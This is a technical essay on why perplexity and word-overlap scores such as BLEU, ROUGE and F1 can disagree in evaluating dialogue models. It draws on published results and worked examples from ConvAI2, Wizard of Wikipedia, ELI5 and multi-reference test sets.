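BLEU and ROUGE come from translation and summarisation, where the source text determines most of what a good output must contain. *Towards Holistic and Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (Pang, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2020) describes such tasks as having low conditional entropy, meaning that little uncertainty about the output remains once the input is known. Dialogue has high conditional entropy. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker suggests going to see a movie. The chatbot answers "Nah, let's do something active", while the person in the test set agreed and named a film. The chatbot's reply is reasonable but has a low BLEU score.

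In the Dialogue Dodecathlon, the fine-tuned model has an F1 of 38.4 on Wizard of Wikipedia and 9.9 on Twitter. On Wizard of Wikipedia, Shuster and colleagues gave the model the Wikipedia sentence that the human speaker had used for the reply, so the input contains many of the reference's words. In a published sample about orcs, their multi-task model copies twelve words in a row from the Wikipedia sentence it was given. In the Twitter sample, someone writes that they are reading something fantastic and the model thanks them, but nothing in the input would have helped it predict the words of the real reply.

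The supplied sentence also makes the human reply easier to predict. On the Wizard of Wikipedia validation set, perplexity is 16.8 without it and 8.7 with it. The documents supplied for ELI5 lower perplexity only from 21.3 to 21.2, and the pictures in IGC don't help at all.

F1 on Wizard of Wikipedia therefore depends heavily on which version of the task a paper uses. Lian, Tang and Wang report a best F1 on seen topics of 16.7 without Wikipedia text and 22.0 with retrieved text. Shuster and colleagues report that an older model given the exact sentence reached 35.5, even though its perplexity was 23.1. That perplexity may come from a different dictionary, but it is nearly three times the fine-tuned model's 8.3, while the older model's F1 is only 2.9 points lower. Copying from the right sentence probably accounts for much of the score.

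A narrow range of replies should improve both kinds of score, and across the twelve tasks it mostly does. Ranking the tasks by the fine-tuned model's perplexity and by its F1 gives a rank correlation of about 0.6, which rises to about 0.8 without ELI5. The model's perplexity is almost twice as high on ELI5 as on ConvAI2 (21.0 against 11.1), but its F1 is slightly higher (23.1 against 21.6). ELI5 answers are so long that any two of them share many common words, whatever their topics.

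Shuster and colleagues also used different overlap scores for different tasks, choosing the one most common in the literature on each so that they could compare their models with earlier work. For eight tasks this was F1. The table shows the other four tasks, with the fine-tuned model's score first and the multi-task model's second in each cell.

| Task | Customary score | Value | F1 on the same task |
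|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Average BLEU | 8.1, 8.4 | 19.5, 19.3 |
| ELI5 | Average ROUGE | 22.6, 20.7 | 23.1, 21.3 |
| Image Chat | ROUGE-L, first turn only | 43.8, 39.7 | 13.0, 12.9 |
| IGC | BLEU, responses only | 9.9, 8.2 | 38.4, 41.4 |

The fine-tuned model has better perplexity on all four tasks. The customary score contradicts this ranking on Empathetic Dialogues but not on IGC, while F1 contradicts it on IGC but not on Empathetic Dialogues. The choice of score therefore determines which of these two tasks appears to show a conflict. The perplexity gaps on both are only 0.1, so neither is strong evidence of a real conflict.

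The values in the third column can't be compared with one another either. Image Chat's 43.8 covers only the first turn of each conversation, and the same model's ROUGE-L over all turns is 26.0. Even when the score is the same, a system may rank differently on different tasks. The ELI5 system that Krishna and colleagues built had the best ROUGE-L on a public leaderboard, but when they trained it on Wizard of Wikipedia, it scored below the same rivals. They suggest that its training on whole books favoured long answers, which suit ELI5 better than Wizard of Wikipedia, where replies are one sentence long.

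### A task on which the two scores agree

Wikipedia articles are a useful contrast with chat. *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* trained models to write an article's opening section from its cited sources and web search results, with the real opening section as the only reference. The table shows the best version of each model, all scored with the same dictionary. I converted the paper's log perplexities to ordinary perplexity.

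| Model | Perplexity | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Older sequence-to-sequence network | 156 | 12.7 |
| Transformer, encoder and decoder | 11.8 | 34.2 |
| Transformer, decoder only | 9.2 | 33.6 |
| Decoder with compressed memory | 7.8 | 36.2 |
| The same, with 128 expert subnetworks | 6.9 | 37.9 |
| The same, with 256 expert subnetworks | 6.7 | 38.8 |

Perplexity and ROUGE-L agree on which model is better in 14 of the 15 pairs. The exception is the pair of plain Transformers, whose ROUGE-L scores differ by 0.6. The researchers credit this agreement to Wikipedia's uniform style, which its manual for editors encourages. The opening section of an article usually says what the subject is and then gives the main facts, so the text from a model that has learned this pattern will share many words with the real article.

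They also varied the input while keeping the model the same. When they picked the source paragraphs that best matched the title, perplexity was 11.8 and ROUGE-L was 34.2. When they cheated by picking the paragraphs that shared the most word pairs with the real article, perplexity fell to 5.6 and ROUGE-L rose to 59.3. As on Wizard of Wikipedia, an input that contains more of the answer improves both scores.

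Using a single reference is therefore not enough to make perplexity and overlap disagree. If references cause reversals, it must be because one human reply is a poor sample of the many suitable ones.

### Scores built for one task

Some researchers compare the model's reply with something other than the human reply. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) defines *Knowledge F1* as the F1 overlap between the model's reply and the piece of knowledge that the person used when writing theirs. The score is meant to measure whether a chatbot brings in relevant facts, however it phrases the rest of the reply.

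Another sample from the Dodecathlon shows how Knowledge F1 is calculated. Two people are discussing Havanese dogs, and the supplied knowledge sentence begins by saying that the dog was the first species to be domesticated. The model replies "that's so cool! the dog was the first species to be domesticated!" After the usual cleaning, the reply has 11 words and the full knowledge sentence has 22, with 7 in common, so Knowledge F1 is 2 × 7 / (11 + 22) = 0.42. The score doesn't depend on what the person actually said next or on whether the reply fits the conversation, and this one doesn't follow very naturally from a chat about one breed. A program that always returned the knowledge sentence would score 1, the maximum.

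The paper used both scores to compare chatbots that look up Wikipedia passages with chatbots that don't. The lookup raised ordinary F1, but it raised Knowledge F1 much more, which suggests that the gain came from the facts in the replies.

Knowledge F1 can also rank models differently from a score based on the human reply. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists results on seen topics for two of these systems, RAG and FiD-RAG, which both retrieve five documents from Wikipedia but combine them differently. FiD-RAG has a higher Knowledge F1 than RAG (29.7 versus 26.5) but a lower ROUGE-L against the human reply (23.0 versus 23.5). The ROUGE-L difference is small, so the comparison mainly shows that more overlap with the knowledge need not bring more overlap with the human reply.

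The ELI5 leaderboard has a stricter score, called KILT ROUGE-L. It equals ordinary ROUGE-L if the first document the system retrieved is one annotators marked as supporting the answer, and zero otherwise. BART has an ordinary ROUGE-L of 20.6, but it retrieves nothing, so its KILT ROUGE-L is 0. RAG has a lower ordinary ROUGE-L, 14.1, but a higher KILT ROUGE-L, 1.7.

Krishna and colleagues found that a system can earn credit for retrieval in the KILT score even when its answers don't depend on what it retrieved. When they gave their own trained system randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraphs in place of the retrieved ones, its ordinary ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2.

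### Why perplexity copes better with a single reply

Perplexity and overlap are measured against the same single human reply, but that reply is a poorer standard for overlap because a decoder must output one reply, while the model can give probability to many at once.

Suppose four replies to the emergency call are equally common among people and share no words. Model A gives each a probability of 0.2. Model B gives 0.7 to one of them and 0.05 to each of the others. Both models give the remaining probability to other replies.

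On a single turn, B may look better. If the person said B's favourite, B gave that reply 0.7 and A gave it only 0.2. But this happens on one turn in four. Over many such turns, the average negative log-probability of the whole reply is

A: −ln 0.2 = 1.61

B: ¼ × (−ln 0.7) + ¾ × (−ln 0.05) = 2.34

The exponentials are 5.0 for A and 10.3 for B, so A has much the better perplexity, here counted per reply instead of per token. This is a general property of the logarithm. If people choose reply r with probability p(r), and the model gives it q(r), the long-run average is

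average = Σ p(r) × (−ln q(r))

which is lowest when q equals p. A test set with one reply per turn is enough to estimate this average, provided that it has many turns.

If both models answer with their most probable reply, each produces one of the four. That reply matches the person's choice one time in four, so both models have an average F1 of 0.25 even though their perplexities differ. Similarly, the two Dodecathlon models have almost the same F1 on Twitter despite very different perplexities.

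The example produces a tie on F1, however, and a reversal needs something more. B's replies would have to share more words with the human replies than A's do, even though B predicts those replies less well. (Which reply would maximise the expected F1 is a separate question, which belongs to the fourth explanation.)

### Experiments with several references

Researchers have tried to get more human replies for each turn by searching for them in other conversations, paying crowdworkers to write them, or employing trained annotators.

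Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *deltaBLEU*, searched 29 million Twitter exchanges. For each of 2,114 test conversations, they retrieved up to 15 replies from exchanges in which both the message and the reply resembled the originals. Five crowdworkers rated how well each retrieved reply suited its new conversation, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1. Some of the retrieved replies were very poor. One, rated −0.8, was "well then! why were the biscuits needed?", which came from an exchange about gravy on biscuits but was retrieved for a message from someone who wanted a race to have about five laps.

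Their score, deltaBLEU, uses these ratings as weights. A word or word sequence that matches a reference counts for as much as the best-rated reference that contains it. If that reference has a negative rating, the match lowers the score. Suppose a reply has five words and the best reference is rated 0.8. Two of the reply's words occur in that reference, one occurs only in a reference rated −0.8, and two occur nowhere. Ordinary BLEU would give a single-word precision of 3/5, or 0.6. The weighted version is

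(0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8) / (5 × 0.8) = 0.2

Gupta and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write new replies for the DailyDialog test set. For each of 6,740 turns, a worker read the conversation up to that point and wrote four different replies, bringing the number of references to five. In a check on 100 turns, other workers judged 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, close to the 95% for the originals. The software scores a chatbot's reply against all five references and keeps the highest score.

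One of their examples shows how adding references can change the score of a single reply. A restaurant guest asks for the check, and the chatbot says it will grab the check and be right back. Human raters gave this reply the top mark. The original reference is a question about how everything was, so the reply's BLEU-2 is only 0.03. With the new references, which include "i 'll be right back with it .", the score rises to 0.33.

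The largest set is DailyDialog++, which Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) describe in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*. In-house annotators wrote five extra replies for each of 19,071 conversations. Their instructions were to avoid generic replies such as "Okay" and to write at least eight to ten words. Other annotators checked the results.

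All three groups then tested whether the extra references made overlap scores more informative, but they used different tests.

- Galley and colleagues took pairs of systems and compared the difference in score with the difference in human ratings, over batches of 100 replies.
- Gupta and colleagues compared scores and ratings for 500 individual replies, from four chatbots and a person.
- Sai and colleagues tested how well the scores separate suitable human replies from random replies taken from other conversations, so their figures are not correlations with ratings of chatbot output.

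| Experiment | Score | Correlation, one reference | Correlation, several references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galley and colleagues | BLEU-2, well-rated references only | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Galley and colleagues | BLEU-2, all references | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Galley and colleagues | deltaBLEU, all references | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Gupta and colleagues | BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Gupta and colleagues | BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
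| Gupta and colleagues | ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Sai and colleagues | BLEU-2 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Sai and colleagues | BLEU-4 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Sai and colleagues | ROUGE-L | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The correlation rises in every row, though it remains modest. For plain BLEU on Twitter, the gain is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for one reference (0.18 to 0.34) and for the well-rated references (0.27 to 0.42) overlap. Adding the poorly rated references lowers plain BLEU's correlation, so the quality of the references matters as well as their number. The Twitter references may also cover only a small part of the range of possible replies, since the search looked for replies similar to the original.

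In the DailyDialog++ test, BLEU-2 distinguishes suitable replies from random ones 69% of the time with several references, up from 58% with one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. BLEU-4 reaches only 54%, probably because few replies to the same turn share a sequence of four words.

Gupta and colleagues found that most of the gain from adding references comes from the first three to five, and that it levels off at about eight. They add that the number should depend on the turn, since "What did you do yesterday?" allows more answers than "Would you like to dance?". A dataset of conversations about films supports this. For *Towards Exploiting Background Knowledge for Building Conversation Systems* (2018), workers had to search documents about the film for three suitable replies to each turn. For some turns, such as factual questions, they could find only one, and 22% of the test items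 ended up with a single reference.

### The effect on rankings

A higher correlation for individual replies doesn't necessarily change which system comes first. Gupta and colleagues also scored four chatbots and a set of human-written replies on the whole test set. One chatbot, the dual encoder, retrieves stored replies, and the other three generate their own. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

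| Source of replies | BLEU-2: one reference, several | ROUGE-L: one reference, several |
|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder | 4.0, 6.3 | 15.2, 22.2 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | 5.2, 9.8 | 18.5, 29.3 |
| HRED | 6.0, 10.6 | 20.0, 30.4 |
| CVAE | 6.6, 10.3 | 20.9, 30.0 |
| Person | 5.1, 16.4 | 16.8, 35.0 |

Human replies come fourth out of five on both scores when there is one reference, but first by a wide margin when there are several. Among the chatbots, only HRED and CVAE swap places, and the gaps between them are small.

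The experiment may exaggerate the improvement for human replies. These replies came from the new references, and one worker wrote four references for each turn. A human reply was therefore probably scored against others by the same writer, who may have reused favourite words.

*DialoGPT* (2019) reported a different result for Microsoft's chatbot of that name, which was tested on 6,000 Reddit conversations with several references each. The chatbot's best version had a higher BLEU than human replies held out for comparison. Adding references evidently doesn't guarantee that human replies will get the highest BLEU.

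### Irrelevant answers on ELI5

ELI5 is a harder test because its public leaderboard version has about 12 human answers per question. The software compares a system's answer with all of them and keeps the best match. If ROUGE-L's main problem were too few references, it should work well on ELI5.

Krishna and colleagues tested this with two kinds of useless answer: the answer to a randomly chosen training question, and the question itself repeated five times. They also scored the longest human answer to each question against the remaining human answers. The table gives the validation scores. RAG and BART + DPR are earlier systems that retrieve Wikipedia passages before answering.

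| Answer | F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Random training answer | 17.8 | 16.2 |
| Question repeated five times | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| RAG | 17.2 | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 25.6 | 24.4 |
| Longest human answer | 26.7 | 21.2 |

The repeated question scores higher on ROUGE-L than two real systems and only 1.2 points lower than the longest human answer. The researchers' own system scores 3.2 points higher than that human answer. But when the researchers showed people both answers without saying which was which, people preferred the human answer in 68% of judgements and the system's in 14%, and the rest were ties.

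In one published example, the question is about protecting electronics from solar flares. A random answer about fast and slow internet lanes has a ROUGE-L of 19.4, higher than the human answer's 18.6.

F1 ranks the answers a little better than ROUGE-L does. Under F1, the human answer scores highest and the repeated question lowest, but a random answer still scores slightly higher than RAG.

The human answers may score low partly because Reddit users can read earlier answers and may try to add something different. That doesn't explain why repeating the question scores so well. Long answers contain many common words, and the question contains some of the topic's terms, so a text can match any of the 12 references reasonably well without answering anything.

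This also weakens the two main ELI5 reversals. In the original ELI5 comparison, the sequence-to-sequence model beat the language model with the document by 1.9 points of ROUGE-1. Those scores used a single reference and a different version of ROUGE, so the margins are not directly comparable. But if ROUGE-L separates a human answer from a repeated question by only 1.2 points, a 1.9-point lead on a related score is poor evidence of better answers.

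### Would more references remove the reversals?

Differences between tasks matter when comparing scores from different datasets, or from different versions of Wizard of Wikipedia. They can't cause a reversal within one test set, because both models answer the same turns and are scored against the same references.

Chance in which reply was recorded can't explain the solid reversals either. It strongly affects scores on single turns but averages out over the 10,405 replies in the Twitter test set. If the difference between two models' ROUGE-1 scores on one reply has a standard deviation of 20 points, a generous guess, then the standard error of the average difference is 20 / √10,405, or about 0.2 points. The multi-task model leads by 2.9 points, so a new set of human replies from the same users would almost certainly give the same ranking.

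Using several references per turn could still change a ranking, depending on how the software combines the scores. Suppose a bland reply has an F1 of 0.3 against each of five references, and a specific reply has 0.8 against one of them and 0.05 against the other four. Averaging the scores puts the bland reply ahead, 0.30 to 0.20, while counting only the best match puts the specific reply ahead, 0.8 to 0.3. A large test set with one reference per turn also favours the bland reply, so averaging over more references would make the result more precise without changing the winner.

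Experiments offer some support for both effects. Sai and colleagues found that the correlation for BLEU-2 rose from 0.22 to 0.39 with the average and to 0.36 with the maximum, so most of the benefit in that test could have come from reducing noise. In the DailyDialog experiment, human replies rose from fourth to first. That change is too large to be noise on 6,740 turns, so taking the maximum probably did help replies that were good but unusual.

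Galley and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues did not report perplexity for their systems, so we can't tell from their results whether extra references would bring the perplexity and overlap rankings together. A direct test would collect at least four new reference replies for each turn in a sample of the Dodecathlon's Twitter data, then rescore the fine-tuned and multi-task models using both the average and the maximum score across references. If the fine-tuned model overtook the multi-task model on ROUGE-1 only with the maximum, the single reference would have caused that reversal. The two models' replies would need to be similar in length, since the multi-task model's lead may come from writing more.

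## Fourth explanation: good prediction and high overlap are different goals

Perplexity and F1 could rank two models in opposite orders even if the models shared a dictionary and a decoder and the test set had many human replies for every turn. As the emergency-call example showed, expected perplexity is lowest when a model gives each reply the same probability that people do. Expected F1 depends on the single string the model outputs, and is highest for the string that shares the most words, relative to its length, with the replies people are likely to give, even if nobody would ever say it.

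### The best distribution and the best string

Imagine that people answer a question about their interests with "i like dogs", "i like tea" or "i like jazz", each a third of the time. Model A has learned these proportions exactly. It gives "i" and "like" a probability of 1 and each last word a probability of 1/3. Ignoring the end marker, its perplexity per word is

exp((0 + 0 + ln 3) / 3) = 1.44

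and no model can do better on this question. Whichever of the three replies A gives, it matches the person's reply exactly one time in three. The rest of the time, two of the three words match, so

expected F1 = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.78

Model B nearly always stops after "i like", so it gives each possible last word a probability of only 0.001. Its perplexity is exp(−ln 0.001 / 3) = 10. But "i like" has an F1 of 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.80 whichever last word the person used. B therefore has a higher F1 than A, even though it predicts what people say far worse and doesn't finish its sentence.

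Stopping early gives a higher expected F1 because an extra word helps only if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1. After "i like", that threshold is 0.40, but each possible last word has only a 0.33 chance of matching.

Different strings maximize other overlap scores. Under BLEU-2, "i like" scores 0.61 because of the length penalty, while a complete reply has an expected score of 0.72. Recall-based ROUGE-1 would be highest for "i like dogs tea jazz", which contains every word that anyone might use. So the reversal between A and B is specific to F1.

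Extra references don't always remove the reversal. Averaging F1 over all three human replies leaves the scores at 0.78 and 0.80. Counting only the best match gives A a perfect score and removes the reversal, but a different pair of models can still produce one. For example, model C might give each of the three replies a probability of 0.15 and "ok" 0.55, while model D gives "i like tea" 0.998 and the other two replies 0.001 each. C has the better perplexity, 1.9 against D's 4.6. But with greedy decoding, C answers "ok", which matches none of the references, and D answers "i like tea", which matches one perfectly.

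### The fixed reply that beat every ConvAI2 entrant

The ConvAI2 competition has a real counterpart to "i like", the fixed reply "i am you to do and your is like". It beats Hugging Face's model on the hidden test set, with an F1 of 19.6 against 19.5. Dinan and colleagues report a wider lead on the validation set, 20.5 against 19.1.

Nonsense can score this well because very common words often match words in the human replies. The string has nine words and human replies average 11.9, so an F1 of 0.196 corresponds to roughly two matching words per reply. The string contains no "a" or "the", perhaps because the usual text cleaning deletes articles before matches are counted. The organisers took the result as another reason to reconsider F1 as a score for dialogue.

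A program that only ever outputs this string has no usable perplexity, but an argument about image models shows how to build a version with a good one. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, asked what happens when a good model p is mixed with a model q that produces only noise:

mixture = 0.01 p + 0.99 q

Ninety-nine out of a hundred images from this mixture are noise. But the probability of a real image is at least a hundredth of what it was under p, so the negative log-probability rises by at most ln 100, or 4.61. That is a tiny increase for images, where the totals for two models can differ by thousands even at 32 by 32 pixels. Conversely, a table of stored training images produces convincing pictures but has a very poor likelihood on new ones. Theis and colleagues concluded that likelihood and the look of the samples are "largely independent".

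Chat replies are much shorter than images, so the same mixture increases the loss per token more. Spread over a 12-word reply, 4.61 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.47, compared with only 1.04 over a typical ELI5 answer of 131 words. But a chatbot with greedy decoding can go wrong even when only half of the mixture is noise.

A hypothetical entry could mix Hugging Face's model half and half with the fixed reply. At worst this halves the probability of each human reply, so perplexity rises by a factor of at most 2^(1/11.9), or 1.06, from 16.28 to about 17.3. The next-best perplexity in the competition was 29.01. With greedy decoding, the entry would output the nonsensical "i am you to do and your is like" every time, because the next word of that string always has at least half of the probability. It would have come first on F1 and second on perplexity.

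Teacher forcing is why perplexity hardly changes. Once the human reply departs from the fixed string, that string has zero probability, and the mixture predicts the remaining words exactly as Hugging Face's model does. Theis and colleagues make a similar point about classification. A mixture that mostly generates noise can still label real images well, because a real image is so unlikely under the noise model that nearly all the weight shifts to the good model.

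### Overconfident models and nearly tied words

More realistic models can also differ in perplexity but write the same replies. The temperature setting divides all of a model's raw token scores, or logits, by the same positive constant, which changes the probabilities but not their order. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so every reply stays the same, and so do its F1, BLEU and ROUGE scores.

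For example, suppose the logits for three possible next words are 2, 1 and 0, and people use these words 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

| Constant | Probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 2.8 |

Greedy decoding picks the same word in all three rows. The top row describes an overconfident model, which has much worse perplexity even though it picks the same word. Overconfidence alone therefore leaves the models tied on F1. If the overconfident model is also slightly better at putting the right word first, it scores higher on F1 despite its worse perplexity.

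The argument is exact only for greedy decoding. Beam search adds up log-probabilities over several steps, and rescaling can change which total is highest. Rescaling also affects sampling, which uses the probabilities themselves.

Researchers could check for this cause with little computation by choosing, for each model, the constant that gives the lowest perplexity on validation data, applying it to the test set, and comparing the models again. If a reversal disappears, overconfidence caused it.

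Small changes in probability can also change the reply a lot. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.31 and "no" 0.30 as the first word, and a little more training swaps the two figures. If the human reply is "yes i have two dogs at home", the swap adds 0.03 to the negative log-probability of the first word, which would raise the perplexity on this seven-word reply from 20 to about 20.1. But the greedy reply might change from "yes i have two dogs" to "no i live alone", and F1 would drop from 0.83 to 0.18.

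Over thousands of replies, random swaps like this mostly cancel out. Swaps affect the total when they all go in the same direction, for instance when the end marker becomes slightly more likely everywhere and replies get shorter.

### Training beyond the lowest perplexity

Training usually stops when the loss on validation data, and with it the perplexity, stops falling. In *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019) trained a Transformer on DailyDialog for 300,000 steps, although its validation loss was lowest after about 10,000 to 20,000. Most of their 17 automatic scores, which did not include perplexity, improved until about step 100,000 and then levelled off.

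The table compares test scores at the lowest validation loss with those after 150 passes through the training data, or roughly 70,000 steps. It also shows the scores of replies drawn at random from the training data. BLEU is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Score | Lowest validation loss | After 150 passes | Random replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 14.2 | 33.3 | 9.0 |
| BLEU-2 | 13.5 | 33.3 | 12.1 |
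| BLEU-3 | 13.0 | 32.8 | 13.0 |
| BLEU-4 | 11.9 | 31.5 | 12.5 |
| Words per reply | 8.6 | 11.5 | 13.5 |

BLEU more than doubled while the model became worse at predicting human replies. Both columns come from one training run with one dictionary and greedy decoding, so a change of dictionary or decoder can't explain the disagreement. Longer replies explain part of the rise in BLEU. Human replies in this test average 14.1 words, so the length penalty would have risen from about 0.53 to 0.80, a factor of 1.5, while BLEU-1 rose by a factor of 2.3.

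Csaky and colleagues doubted that the later model was better. They pointed out that many inputs occur in both the training and the test data, so a model that memorised the training conversations could reproduce some of the test replies. They also noted that replies from overfitted models sometimes become too specific and irrelevant. They left a human evaluation for later.

A new calculation supports the suspicion about memorised replies. Suppose 22% of the later model's replies were exact copies of the human reply, and the rest scored the same as before. BLEU-1 would then be 0.22 × 100 + 0.78 × 14.2 = 33.1, and BLEU-4 would be 31.3. BLEU-2 and BLEU-3 also come within a point of the reported values. The whole gain could therefore come from about a fifth of the test set, though this doesn't prove that the model copied.

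Such copying would affect the two kinds of score very differently. An exact copy gets the maximum BLEU, and a bad reply can't score below zero. The loss has no upper limit, so the overfitted model can lose more on the replies it confidently gets wrong than it gains on those it has memorised.

The researchers also published replies to three inputs that were not in the training data. The early model answered advice about improving one's grades with "i want to be a great singer." The overfitted model answered "i really appreciate it . thanks .", which fits better. The overfitted model answered a remark about a starting salary with "do you know what it is ?", which doesn't fit. Both models gave the same answer to the third input.

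### Training against repetition and contradiction

Another way to separate the two goals is to train a model for something other than likelihood. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty for unwanted tokens to the usual loss:

loss = −Σ ln p(human token) − α × Σ ln(1 − p(unwanted token))

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. One version penalizes tokens that repeat a phrase from earlier in the model's own reply, and another penalizes tokens that copy a phrase from the conversation history or other input. All the models start from the same network pretrained on Reddit, and the main results use greedy decoding.

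On the ConvAI2 validation set, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 11.4 and an F1 of 19.9. The penalty on repetition reduced the share of repeated phrases from 2.1% to 0.05%, close to the human rate of 0.04%, and F1 rose to 20.3. The penalty on copying reduced the share of copied phrases from 11.3% to 3.3%, and F1 fell to 19.4. Perplexity stayed "essentially constant", so large changes in what the model wrote had little effect on either score.

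The results on two other tasks are more informative.

| Training | Wizard of Wikipedia: perplexity, F1 | ELI5: perplexity, F1 | ELI5: repeated phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 8.3, 36.8 | 21.0, 13.0 | 61.7% |
| Penalty on copying | 8.8, 34.6 | 21.4, 16.3 | 32.2% |
| Penalty on repetition | 8.3, 37.1 | 21.4, 18.3 | 5.5% |
| Both penalties | 8.5, 35.8 | 21.8, 18.4 | 7.8% |

The four models form six pairs on each task, one of which ties on perplexity. On Wizard of Wikipedia, perplexity and F1 rank the other five pairs the same way. On ELI5, with the same training method, they rank all five in opposite ways, although the smallest F1 gap is only 0.1.

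The difference probably arises because the ordinary model had a different fault on each dataset. On ELI5, it repeated itself, and repeated words rarely add new matches. On Wizard of Wikipedia, it repeated only 1.4% of its phrases but copied heavily from its input. Copying raises F1 there because the input contains the sentence that the human speaker used.

The ELI5 reversals may depend on greedy decoding, though. The fine-tuned model in the Dialogue Dodecathlon has the same ELI5 perplexity as the ordinary model here, 21.0, but its F1 is 23.1 with beam search and tuned settings. Blocking repeated phrases during decoding might therefore have removed the difference in F1 without any change in training. When Li and colleagues reran Wizard of Wikipedia with a beam of five, the ordinary model moved slightly ahead of the one with the repetition penalty, 37.3 to 37.1.

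Penalising the overuse of common words on ConvAI2 brought the model's use of frequent words down by 9 percentage points, to the human rate, but both perplexity and F1 got slightly worse. So moving away from pure likelihood training doesn't necessarily make the scores disagree.

Their experiment on contradictions shows a limit of perplexity unrelated to F1. The ordinary model gave contradictory sentences a perplexity of 12.5 and neutral ones 36.7, probably because a contradiction tends to repeat words from the sentence it contradicts. When a neutral sentence was paired with a contradictory one, the neutral sentence had the lower perplexity in only 18% of pairs. After training with contradictions as the unwanted text, that figure rose to 78%, and the perplexity of contradictions rose to 248.9. Perplexity on ordinary ConvAI2 replies got slightly worse, from 11.4 to 11.9. People seldom contradict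 themselves in the test set, so perplexity there gives almost no information about how likely a model is to contradict itself.

*A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) says that scores on held-out data, including perplexity, can't capture some qualitative aspects of a model's behaviour, but describes them as still the simplest, least resource-intensive and most scalable way to compare models.

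### Chat models trained on preferences

Modern chat models begin as base models, which learn only to predict text. In post-training, developers train them further to follow instructions and produce replies that people or other models rate highly. This training no longer aims only to match human text, so perplexity on human replies should get worse.

In 2026, Kang and colleagues measured this for seven pairs of models. The table shows four of the pairs, with the base model first in each cell. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and the models had to predict the human user's next message. "Own replies" is each model's perplexity on text it generated for the Reddit conversations.

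| Model | Reddit, human replies | WildChat, human replies | Reddit, own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7, 13.4 | 3.6, 4.1 | 17, 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2, 23.2 | 4.3, 5.3 | 19, 7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9, 32.2 | 3.8, 5.9 | 16, 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3, 86.0 | 3.8, 6.4 | 21, 3 |

Perplexity on human replies rose in every pair. On Reddit, the increase ranged from a quarter to more than sixfold. The post-trained models have much lower perplexity on their own replies than the base models do. They concentrate their probability on a narrow range of text and assign very low probability to what people write. Some of the increase may therefore come from the kind of overconfidence that dividing the logits by a constant would reduce.

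These figures cover all of post-training, including reasoning training for Qwen3, so they don't isolate the effect of preferences. The inputs also differed, because the base models continued a plain transcript while the post-trained models received instructions to write as the user. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment that gives more direct evidence. In it, training a simulated user to please an automatic judge lowered the likelihood it assigned to real human replies.

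Kang and colleagues did not measure overlap with the human replies, so we can't tell from their results whether post-training also produces rank reversals. A reversal would require F1 to rise, or at least to fall less than it does for some other model, while perplexity gets worse. But a polite, complete assistant-style answer could easily share fewer words with a Reddit comment than a base model's reply does, and then both scores would get worse.

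### Local prediction and whole answers

In the ELI5 paper, Fan and colleagues explain more specifically why their language models can have good perplexity but low ROUGE. They write that perplexity and their missing-word test "focus on local prediction" and give little information about whether a whole answer is appropriate.

Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each word of a person's reply from the words that person wrote before it. This is easier than writing a reply, because the last few words often make the next one predictable. A model that relies mainly on nearby words can therefore achieve good perplexity but drift off topic or repeat itself when it writes its own replies.

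To check this, Fan and colleagues looked at which parts of the input most influenced each model's first word. The language model relied strongly on the text just before the answer. The multi-task sequence-to-sequence model spread its attention more evenly over relevant parts of the question and document. This fits their account, but it covers only the first word, and the models also differ in training. They suggest that the language model's good perplexity also came from learning to predict the question and document as well as the answer, which gave it far more text to learn from.

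Local errors do more damage in longer responses. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each word. It would finish a 12-word chat reply without going off course 89% of the time, but a 130-word answer only 27% of the time. Perplexity averages over words, so a fault that occurs once in a hundred words would barely change it. This may be why the clearest reversals between models that share both a dictionary and a decoder come from ELI5.

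But the goals don't have to conflict even there, since the multi-task model has the best perplexity and the best ROUGE-1. Extra training in text prediction improved its perplexity without the loss of ROUGE seen in the language models.

### How often the goals conflict

The examples with "i like" and with mixtures of models prove that reversals are possible under ideal test conditions. They don't show how often real models behave that way, because nobody would train a chatbot to stop after two words or to repeat a fixed string half the time. Models trained for likelihood on the same data usually improve on both scores, as in most of the Dodecathlon comparisons and on Wikipedia articles.

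Theis and colleagues discuss similar evidence from an earlier study of images, which found that models with a better likelihood also produced samples that fooled people more often. But all of the study's models were trained for likelihood, and its images were small patches. Theis and colleagues warned that the correlation might disappear for models with other training objectives. The dialogue results partly fit this warning, since unlikelihood training produced five reversals on ELI5 but none on Wizard of Wikipedia.

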